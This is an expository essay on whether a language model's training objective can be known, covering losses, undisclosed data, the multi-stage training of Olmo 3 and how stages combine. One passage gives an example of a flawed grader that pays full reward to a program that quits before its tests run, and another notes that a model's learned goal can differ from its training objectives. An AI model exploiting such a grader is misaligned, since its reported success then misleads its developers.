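# How far the training objective of a language model can be known: multi-stage training and undisclosed data

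## The claim that a language model's objective and data are known

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Engineers write a relatively short program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve, and these numbers, rather than handwritten rules, determine which words it picks. Researchers who have a copy of a finished model can read every number in it and still be unable to say how it answers a question. Yet they seem to know quite precisely what the model was trained to do.

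Many neuroscientists and interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, have built on this apparent knowledge of a model's objective and data. Nobody has a specification of the brain. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) could only hypothesise that the brain optimises something, and that what it optimises differs between regions and over development. A trained network, however, supposedly has a known objective, learning rule and data, from which a scientist can explain much of its behaviour. Such an account is an *objective-level explanation*, which draws on the objective, data, architecture and learning rule but does not describe the mechanism inside the network.

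Researchers first made this claim about fairly small networks trained on one task with a public dataset. Frontier language models, the largest and most capable of their time, are a harder case, and explaining why requires looking at the parts of the claim in some detail.

### Networks, losses and next-token prediction

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the units after it. The weights hold what the network has learned. The *architecture* determines which units can pass numbers to one another. Designers need to choose one because there are unmanageably many ways to connect the units. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) count about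 18 quintillion possible wirings for a network of eight units whose connections are either on or off.

Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, describe a typical study as a learning problem, an architecture and a training algorithm. In the simplest kind of learning problem there are $N$ examples, each with an input $x^{(i)}$ and a target answer $y^{(i)}$. The network turns the input into an output $F(x^{(i)}, \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A *loss function* $\ell$ measures how far the output lies from the target, and training lowers the average:

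$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F(x^{(i)},\theta),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

The weights start at random values. The *learning rule* then changes them in small steps, and the usual rule is gradient descent:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

The rule moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The engineers choose the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the step. Each step uses a small random sample of the dataset, because calculating the loss over all of it every time would take too much computation.

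Reinforcement learning has no target answers. The network produces an output and receives a score called a reward, and training changes the weights to raise the total reward. A *training objective* is the average loss or reward, over a distribution of data, that a training procedure lowers or raises by changing the weights.

A language model applies this machinery to text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, and a series of attention blocks adds information from the earlier text to each vector, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal features if "baseball"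 came earlier. A last layer gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. All current large language models use this architecture, called the Transformer, or a close variant.

The objective for such a model is next-token prediction, and the loss that goes with it is the *cross-entropy*. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

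Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in the text. A token assigned probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one assigned 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss a great deal. The targets come from the text itself, so developers can train on enormous amounts of internet text without labeling it.

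Training on this loss over a large corpus is called *pretraining*. It is the first and usually the largest *stage* of training, where a stage is a phase with its own data and its own loss or reward. *Post-training* follows. Keller and Eisenmann mention fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, reinforcement learning from the judgements of human raters, and further training that makes a model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. These later stages matter to the claim that the objective is known because the cross-entropy formula usually quoted for language models describes the first stage.

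### Where the claim comes from

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) state the claim most plainly in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. They conclude that people understand such networks much better through the code that produces them than through the trained weights, and they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn and develop before asking how they compute.

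The argument rests on compressibility, meaning whether a short description can replace a long one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows of a comparably short set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording report that networks trained on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, are hard to compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed versions make no sense to a human reader. They attribute this to the world the networks learn about. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, and because no principle yields such facts, they have to be learned one at a time. A trained network therefore combines a short recipe with a very long list of particular facts, and a person can keep only the recipe in mind.

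Lillicrap and Kording write that understanding an ImageNet network must be far easier than understanding a brain, because for the network "we have all the information" and can run any experiment we like. Others have since echoed this remark. But they concede that although the architecture, loss, learning rule and optimisation method fit into small equations and formal recipes, the data does not. A person who heard the contents of all the images and their labels read out would still not grasp them as a whole. So "all the information" means that the files exist and that anyone can get them and repeat the training, but not that anyone has taken in what they contain. Lillicrap and Kording also list GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, among the systems whose trained workings nobody understands well, but their remark about having all the information is about ImageNet.

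In the same year, Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a research programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They named three components that the designer of a network specifies: objective functions, learning rules and architectures. The designer does not specify the responses of individual units, which emerge from training. Richards and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists look for the same three components in the brain, instead of cataloguing what single neurons respond to.

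The division into objective, architecture and learning rule has no separate place for data, and other authors classify it differently. Yang and Wang group the dataset with the loss as part of the learning problem. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, lists training data as a fourth design dimension beside the other three. Doerig and colleagues likewise treat datasets as something the researcher chooses, and say that the choice of datasets, objectives and learning rules strongly affects both the behaviour and the internal states of a network. These differences matter a good deal when someone claims that "the objective" is known.

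Work on "why" questions best shows what the programme can achieve. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) ask why human vision and hearing work as they do. They optimise networks for particular tasks and see when the results resemble people who perform the same task. Suppose that people show some quirk when they recognise faces. One can train one network to tell faces apart and another, with the same architecture, to name objects. If only the face network shows the quirk, the quirk is probably a consequence of the task and the images that go with it. The reasoning works because the experimenter chooses the objective and the data, and can change either while holding everything else fixed.

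According to *Beyond the reducing valve*, a large comparison of models found that quite different architectures and objectives predict the brain's visual representations almost equally well. A match between a network and a brain therefore does not identify one objective as the reason for the match. This limits what can be inferred about a brain from a network, but it does not affect what the experimenter knows about the network's own objective.

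These papers also have overlapping authors. Lillicrap co-wrote two of them, Kording co-wrote the first of those two, and both Kording and Richards co-wrote the paper by Doerig and colleagues. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers, but the argument doesn't depend on how many people agree with it.

The clearest statement of this claim for language models comes from a group of psychologists and computer scientists, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Much about AI systems is hard to interpret, they write, but the function that training optimises is "one aspect that we understand well", since humans define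 it explicitly as the training objective. They propose reasoning from that objective to the model's behaviour. For example, because models are trained on next-token prediction, they expect a model to do better when the right answer is a common string of text than when it is a rare one, even in tasks where commonness should make no difference.

Yet Ku and colleagues also note in their introduction that the training data and weights of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that made them. They do not discuss how this affects the claim that the objective is well understood. The two statements are compatible if "objective" means the formula for next-token prediction, which they call the primary objective, and they seem to mean this. The statements are in tension if "objective" means the formula averaged over the data.

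Keller and Eisenmann make the same point more cautiously. They say that researchers understand the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications, and that "we tend to think" we should also know the problem a language model is solving, because we specify it as a loss or a reward. They then point out that models keep showing abilities that nobody predicted from the objective, the data and the architecture. Later they describe the objective as predicting the most likely continuation of a text, a simple description that depends on "leaving aside" any fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, as they do.

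The claim could mean that someone has everything that went into a network, or that those ingredients are enough to explain what the network does. Keller and Eisenmann report that someone might have every ingredient and still fail to predict the result. The dispute about frontier language models starts earlier, with whether anyone has the ingredients.

### Why the data belongs to the objective

A small example shows how little the formula settles by itself. Imagine two collections of text, one of football reports and one of chess reports, in which the phrase "the game ended in a" turns up many times. In the football corpus the next word is "draw" in 30% of cases, and in the chess corpus it is "draw" in 80%. (The figures are invented.) Now train the same model on each corpus with the same cross-entropy loss, and look only at the probability $p$ that it gives to "draw" after this phrase. If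 $q$ is the share of cases in which "draw" really follows, and all other words are lumped together, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value of $p$:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = q$$

The second derivative is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so this is the only minimum. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.3$ on the football corpus and at $p = 0.8$ on the chess corpus. The formula, architecture and learning rule are the same in both cases, but the football model assigns a draw a lower probability than the other ending, while the chess model assigns it a much higher one.

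Even with the same learning rule and starting point, the two corpora push the model in opposite directions from the first step. A network computes a score $z$ and converts it into a probability, here by $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ is $p - q$. Suppose the model starts at $z = 0$, so $p = 0.5$, and gradient descent adjusts $z$ directly with a learning rate of 1. The first step on the football corpus lowers $z$ to $-0.2$ and $p$ to about 0.45, while the first step on the chess corpus raises $z$ to $0.3$ and $p$ to about 0.57.

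Now suppose the developer mixes the two collections, so that a share $\lambda$ of the occurrences of the phrase comes from chess reports. The best value becomes $0.3 + 0.5\lambda$. An outsider who knows the formula and has read both corpora but does not know $\lambda$ can say only that the best value lies between 0.3 and 0.8. A list of sources would not help this outsider much, because the proportions are also part of the objective.

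The formula can also affect what the model learns. If the absolute error replaces the cross-entropy, the average loss is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p$, a straight line in $p$ whose lowest point is at one end. The best value of $p$ is then 0 for the football corpus and 1 for the chess corpus, so a model that reached these values would treat the more common outcome as certain. With the squared error, the best values are 0.3 and 0.8, the same as with the cross-entropy. One therefore has to work out case by case whether a change of formula alters what the model learns.

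The sum treats $p$ as free to take any value, but a real network uses the same weights for many other phrases and cannot fit them all perfectly, and its training stops short of the minimum. More importantly, most long stretches of text occur only once in any corpus. After a unique paragraph there is no 30% or 80% to match, so the model's prediction depends on how it generalises from other passages, which also depends on the architecture and the learning rule. Counting can therefore supply only some of the model's probabilities, and even those require access to the corpus.

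### Five things one might know

When somebody says that the objective of a language model is known, the sentence can refer to at least five different things. The first is the formula, and for pretraining that is the cross-entropy, which any textbook prints. For reinforcement learning there is a formula too, and in a simple version it reads

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

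The objective is to raise the average reward $r$ for the answers $y$ that the model writes to tasks $x$ drawn from some distribution $D$. Someone who knows only this knows almost nothing about the model, because $r$ could measure correct arithmetic, polite phrasing or the number of commas.

The data distribution consists of the texts or tasks used in training and how often each appears. In pretraining, this is the corpus as the model received it, after filtering and with repetitions included. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies the tasks, but the model generates the answers that are scored. Some of the data therefore does not exist before training begins, and the answers change as the model changes.

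The reward that the code computes can differ from the reward that the engineers intended. For example, a training stage meant to teach programming might use a *grader*, which is a program or a language model that scores an output. The design document might specify a reward of 1 for a program that passes ten tests, while the code gives a reward of 1 to any program that ends without reporting a failure. A program that quits before the tests begin would then also receive a reward of 1. Gradient descent changes the weights using the rewards that the code computed, so a person who has read only the description of the stage would be wrong about the training objective.

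The *effective objective* is what the whole training history, as it actually ran, selected for. That history includes every stage, in order, with its duration, its errors and any restarts. The effective objective need not be expressible as a single function. In the toy model, for example, training fully on football reports and then briefly on chess reports leaves $p$ somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, at a value that neither corpus alone would have produced and that nobody set as a target.

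The *learned goal* comes last. It is whatever the finished model itself pursues, if it pursues anything, and it can differ from every objective used in training. Keller and Eisenmann compare this to evolution, whose primary objectives they put as simply as "stay alive" and "reproduce", but which produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. They cite experiments in which Transformer models also appear to optimise intermediate objectives of their own. Someone who knew all the training objectives perfectly would still have to find out by other means what the model had come to pursue. People often miss this step when they say, "We know what it is trying to do, because we trained it to do that." They infer the learned goal from the training objective alone, which is not a valid inference.

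### Who knows it, and in what sense

The claim also doesn't specify who knows the objective and data. The public has published papers, the model's answers and, for an *open-weight model*, a copy of the weights, sometimes with the training data and code. An auditor is an outsider with privileged access, perhaps a government institute or a firm under contract, and sees whatever the law or the developer's consent allows. The developer has the data, code and logs, but it is an organisation and can hold information that no single employee has put together.

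So many authors write "we" that it is easy to overlook a change in who has the knowledge. In Lillicrap and Kording's sentence about ImageNet, "we" can mean nearly anyone, because the images and the recipes are publicly available. If the same sentence were about a frontier language model whose corpus is secret, it could be true only of the people who work for one company.

Knowing something can also mean either having a record of it or understanding it. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, applies this distinction to the insides of a network. A researcher can observe every unit at once and disturb any connection at will, which is far more than biologists can do even with the tiny worm *C. elegans*. Yet researchers with all these details can still struggle to find a satisfying explanation of how the network does its task. Missing recordings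 can't account for that difficulty, and Lindsay takes this as a lesson for neuroscience, where people may blame gaps in their explanations on whatever they could not record. She still thinks it reasonable to expect some description of a network shorter than a list of all its weights and activity.

The distinction also applies to data. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 23,000 years to read a corpus of a trillion words, so no developer has read one in full or ever will. But a developer who has a record of the corpus can search it. For example, a short program can count how often "draw" follows "the game ended in a". Such searches help the developer understand the data, but only on the questions somebody thinks to ask. An outsider without the record cannot make this count even for a single phrase.

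Not every object can be known in both senses. There may be a complete record of the corpus and a fairly complete record of the rewards the code assigned, if the developer kept the logs. But nobody keeps a record of a learned goal. If the model has such a goal, it is somewhere in the weights, and reading it out of them is the problem that objective-level explanation was supposed to avoid.

### The argument against the claim

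With these distinctions in place, the case against applying the claim to frontier language models can be set out in steps.

1. To explain a model's behaviour at the objective level, one needs the objective that shaped the model and the data over which the training averaged it.
2. Developers train frontier language models in many stages, each with its own data and its own loss or reward.
3. In some of these stages the objective is itself a learned network: a *reward model*, trained on preference judgements, gives the scores.
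4. Developers leave much of the data undisclosed.
5. Therefore people do not fully know the effective objective of a frontier language model.

If the conclusion holds, explanations of these models based on their training objectives are missing some of what they require. How much is missing depends on how one reads the premises, each of which is open to disagreement.

The two corpora support the view that explaining a model's behaviour requires data as well as a formula, but they also show that a little data can be enough. Predicting $p$ for one phrase takes only one number, and someone who knew only that chess reports made up most of the corpus could already say whether $p$ would be above or below one half. A defender of the claim that the objective is known can therefore accept that explanation needs some of the data but deny that it needs all of it. The critic then has to show that the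 missing data affects the behaviour in question.

A training process can have many stages and still be fully documented. The number of stages counts against the claim only if the stages interact in a way that prevents us from working out their combined effect from a description of each.

A developer has the reward model's weights and can use it to score any answer, but has no statement of its criterion in words or in a short formula. Lillicrap and Kording would advise explaining the reward model by the loss and data that produced it rather than by its weights. The explanation of the language model then depends on an explanation of the reward model, which in turn depends on a large set of human judgements, and somebody has to know what those contain. A defender of the claim would regard each step as known, while a critic would object that the question has only moved to another dataset.

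Secrecy about training data can establish that the public does not know what the data contains, and that an auditor does not know whatever the developer withholds, but it cannot establish that the developer is ignorant. For that, the critic must show that the developer has the record and does not understand it, which requires different evidence. An argument that combines secrecy and poor understanding to conclude that "nobody knows" uses "know" in two senses, first for having the record and then for understanding it.

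The word "fully" makes the conclusion easy to accept but also rather weak. Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody fully grasps the data behind an ImageNet network either, yet they still thought that its training explained a great deal. The missing information matters only for explanations that depend on it. In the toy case, someone who has never seen the corpus can still explain from the cross-entropy alone why the model gives "draw" a graded probability instead of treating the more common ending as certain. But nobody can explain why that probability is 0.8 rather than 0.3 without the chess reports.

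## How successive training stages combine

Under ideal conditions, the objective of a model is exactly the sum of the objectives of all its training stages, so knowing each one is enough to know the total. Real training meets few of those conditions, and the easiest way to see which ones fail is to look at a model whose training is public.

In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3, a *fully open model*, which means that Ai2 published the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained. It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and the Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents one of the newer fully open models, which went through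 the same sequence of stages.

### The stages of Olmo 3

The 32-billion-weight Think model had six stages, if one counts the extension to long documents separately from the rest of mid-training.

| Stage | Loss or reward | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Cross-entropy | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Cross-entropy | Maths and code problems, questions with answers, instructions, written-out reasoning | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs |
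| Long-context extension | Cross-entropy | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Cross-entropy on example answers | Prompts with answers written by other models | 2.25 million examples, used twice |
| Preference training | Preference loss on pairs of answers | A stronger and a weaker model's answer to each prompt | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores from graders | Maths, code, instruction-following and chat prompts | 104,869 prompts |

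The first three stages use the same loss but different data. In *mid-training*, Ettinger and colleagues continued next-token prediction on text chosen to improve mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They included instructions and written-out reasoning, which one might expect only in post-training, to prepare the model for the later stages. In the long-context stage, they used short texts for about two thirds of the data. Scores on a set of ordinary tasks dropped by 0.8 points with this mix, and by 2.5 points in a trial with the proportions reversed.

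Supervised fine-tuning also uses the cross-entropy, but on the answer to a prompt. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities, as is usual in work on reinforcement learning. The tokens of the prompt do not count. How much this matters is clear from *Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a post-training recipe with eight stages. Its fine-tuning data came to 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion entered the loss. Someone who had the dataset but did not know which tokens the code skipped would be wrong about what the training averaged over.

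About a third of Olmo's fine-tuning examples are maths problems from one public collection, in which each problem appears up to 16 times with different solutions. Two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers, so this stage trained Olmo to imitate systems with their own training histories.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Ai2 used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which in its standard form has the loss

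$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The loss falls as the chosen answer's probability relative to that copy rises compared with the rejected answer's. Ettinger and colleagues took every chosen answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and every rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, relying on the larger model being better overall.

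The effect of this stage depended heavily on the choice of loss. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model had an average benchmark score of 70.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered it to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 72.9. Someone who knew only which texts were used in this stage could not have predicted whether the scores would rise or fall.

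In the reinforcement learning stage the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and a grader scores them. The training then compares each score with the group's mean:

$$A_i = r(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x,y_j)$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and two are correct and earn a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct answers have an advantage $A_i$ of 0.75 and the wrong ones have $-0.25$. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong answers. Programs check the maths, code and instruction-following answers, and another language model grades the chat answers.

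If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is the main reason reinforcement learning usually comes after fine-tuning and preference training. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that these earlier stages supply attempts worth grading, which reinforcement learning needs. The review *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes preference training as adjusting the ranking of answers that the model can already produce after fine-tuning.

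Developers agree only roughly on the order of training stages. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four consecutive reinforcement learning stages after fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues note that the Llama 3.1 models received long-context training before mid-training, the Qwen 2.5 and 3 models received it after mid-training, and GLM 4.5 received it only after supervised fine-tuning. The order would not affect the result if the effects of the stages simply added up.

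### When stages add up

There is a common form of reinforcement learning for which they do. It rewards the model for good answers and charges it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when the stage began:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

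The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. To find the best possible $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log\pi^* - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \beta\log Z$, and putting this into $J$ makes the reference model cancel:

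$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and credits the result to Korbak and colleagues. Their paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior, the reward as evidence about which answers are good, and the trained model as the posterior that combines the two.

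Now run several such stages, each starting from the optimum of the one before and using it as the reference. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by another exponential, so after $K$ stages

$$\log \pi_K(y\mid x) = \log\pi_0(y\mid x) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k(x,y)}{\beta_k} - \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained model. This is the best case for saying that a multi-stage model has a known objective. The stages are equivalent to a single stage with the reward $\sum_k r_k/\beta_k$ and a penalty weight of 1. Because a sum comes out the same in any order, so does the training, just as two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior whichever one arrives first.

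For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, a short one, A, and a detailed one, B. The pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, so the odds of B against A start at $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. A "detail" stage then gives B a reward 1 higher than A's, and a later "brevity" stage gives A a reward 0.5 higher than B's. Both stages use $\beta = 0.5$. The detail stage multiplies the odds by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, giving 1.85, or a probability of 0.65 for B. The brevity stage multiplies them by $e^{-0.5/0.5} = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, giving 0.68, or a probability of 0.40 for B.

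Reversing the stages takes B down to 0.08 first and then up to the same 0.40. A person who sees only the final model cannot recover the two rewards. One stage that favoured B by 0.5 would have given the same result, and so would a detail reward of 3 followed by a brevity reward of 2.5. Someone who also has the pretrained model can recover only the total. The checkpoint between the stages makes it possible to recover each reward difference, because the log-odds of B rise by 2 and then fall by 1, and multiplying these changes by $\beta$ gives the differences. So even in the best case, the composite objective is known only to someone who has the intermediate checkpoints or the records of each stage.

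The formula also assumes that each stage penalises distance from the model it started with. If the brevity stage had used the original pretrained model as its reference, its optimum would have been the pretrained odds times $e^{-1}$, which puts B at 0.08. The detail stage would have had no effect on that optimum. Adding up the objectives therefore requires knowing which checkpoint each penalty refers to.

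### Where the sum breaks down

Supervised fine-tuning does not fit the formula, because its cross-entropy has a fixed target, as in the earlier example of the football and chess reports. Fine-tuning to the optimum therefore replaces the earlier probabilities instead of adding to them. If 90% of the example answers to a prompt are detailed, it takes B to 0.9 whether B began at 0.2 or at 0.65. In practice, much of the earlier model's behavior remains, because fine-tuning is short and covers few of the prompts that people later use.

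DPO fits better because its loss treats $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, so its optimum has the same exponential form, provided that the preferences in the data imply finite differences in reward. It is not clear that Olmo's pairs do, because the answer from the larger model is always preferred. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the difference inside $\sigma$ grows, from about 0.69 at zero to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. If the model could set the probabilities freely, no finite difference would minimize the loss, so the result depends on when training stops. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important for good results, and they treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

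In the reinforcement learning stage they removed the KL penalty. They write that this has become common practice because it allows larger changes to the model, and they did not find that it made training unstable. But with $\beta = 0$ the formula for the optimum no longer applies. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on answers that earn full marks, and a maths problem can have thousands of correct solutions that differ in wording and length. Any mixture of them is optimal. The mixture the model ends up with depends on the model's state at the start of the stage and on the path training took.

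The sum could be defended on the grounds that training stops long before the model reaches such an extreme. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. The objective Ai2 used also limits how strongly a single update can push a token's probability. Stopping early may therefore work like a penalty, and the exponential formula could hold approximately for some unrecorded $\beta$.

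If early stopping takes the place of $\beta$, which is plausible, then the length of the run is part of the objective. Ai2 first released the 32-billion-parameter Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then continued the run for another 21 days and released the result, after 2,300 steps, as Olmo 3.1 Think in December 2025. Ettinger and colleagues say they stopped there because of limited computing power, while performance was still improving. In that case, the limit on computing power determined $\beta$.

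The extra steps of reinforcement learning improved the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. The AlpacaEval score was 69.1 after fine-tuning and 78.6 after preference training. It fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1 after 2,300, the same as before preference training. Repeated runs of AlpacaEval typically differ by only about 1.2 points. It is unclear from the benchmark whether the model had lost what it learned from the preference pairs or only stopped displaying it, but a user would no longer have seen the gain. An earlier stage, the long-context extension, also undid some progress, lowering the 32-billion base model's aggregate maths score from 69.7 to 61.4.

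In the ideal formula, a stage changes the answers only to prompts on which it trains, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts also changes its answers to others. When Ettinger and colleagues trained the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts alone, its instruction-following scores rose and its chat scores fell. When they used a mix of prompts, the model kept its chat scores and still followed instructions about as well. Predicting how a reward affects chat would therefore require knowing what else was in the mix.

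Even the list of prompts depends partly on earlier training. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the team had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it answered correctly more than five times. For lack of time and computing power, they also started from this filtered list for the 32-billion-parameter model, so its training data depended on the 7-billion model's abilities.

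Some changes to Olmo's weights came from averaging models rather than from gradient steps on a loss. The team ran mid-training twice on the 32-billion-parameter model and averaged the resulting weights. The two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on maths, and the averaged model scored 69.7. The final long-context model is an average of three checkpoints, and the fine-tuned Think model is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. The team chose between candidates using benchmark scores and a set of informal questions they call a "vibe-test". This selection shapes the finished model, so it is part of the effective objective, but nobody can write down the function it maximises.

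### Why order matters

A model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the effect of order. Let one stage have the loss $L_0 = \theta^2$, which is lowest at 0, and another the loss $L_1 = (\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Train on $L_0$ until $\theta = 0$, and then take five gradient steps on $L_1$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of $L_1$ is $2(\theta - 1)$, so each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1:

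$$\theta = 1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

In the reverse order, $\theta$ starts at 1 and five steps on $L_0$ take it to $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. The losses, the learning rate and the number of steps in the shorter stage are the same, but the results differ. Neither result minimises $L_0$, $L_1$ or their sum, which is lowest at 0.5.

With KL penalties and a moving reference, order made no difference because each stage added a fixed amount to the log-probabilities, whatever their current values. Here each stage pulls $\theta$ towards a fixed point, so how far $\theta$ moves depends on where it starts. If the later stage ran to convergence, it would erase the earlier one, and the model's objective would simply be that of the last stage. The objective is more complicated when the later stage stops before converging, as with the Olmo stages that stopped early.

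One might still hope to describe the outcome as a compromise. The value 0.67 does minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight 0.33 on $L_0$ and 0.67 on $L_1$. These weights appear nowhere in the training code, however, and one can find them only after working out the result. With more than one weight in the model, even this may be impossible. Let the losses be

$$L_0 = \theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2, \qquad L_1 = (\theta_1-1)^2 + 0.1\,(\theta_2-1)^2$$

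After convergence on $L_0$, five steps on $L_1$ take the parameters partway from the minimum of $L_0$ to that of $L_1$, to $\theta_1 \approx 0.67$ and $\theta_2 \approx 0.10$. Training moves $\theta_2$ more slowly because $L_1$ is flatter in that direction. A sum with weight $w$ on $L_1$ and $1-w$ on $L_0$ has its minimum at $\theta_1 = w$, so $w$ would have to be 0.67, but that weight puts $\theta_2$ at 0.17. No weighted sum of the two losses therefore has its minimum where training stopped. The point (0.658, 0.161) is slightly better than the training result on both losses (0.459 against 0.461 on $L_0$ and 0.187 against 0.189 on $L_1$).

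A language model has billions of weights, and its loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. There is no reason to expect its training stages to combine more simply than those of the toy model, but the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

### Experiments that vary the stages

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test, reported in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*. They trained a student model with 4 billion weights and measured its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. The training stages were fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and *on-policy distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of a teacher model, which here had 14 billion weights.

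The untrained student scored 18.9%. After 200 steps of distillation alone, it scored 29.2%. When Acikgoz and colleagues first improved the student by reinforcement learning, it started distillation at 38.5%, within four points of the teacher, but then fell to 28.4%, losing the earlier gain. As accuracy fell, the student's probabilities kept getting closer to the teacher's, so training was still advancing the distillation objective.

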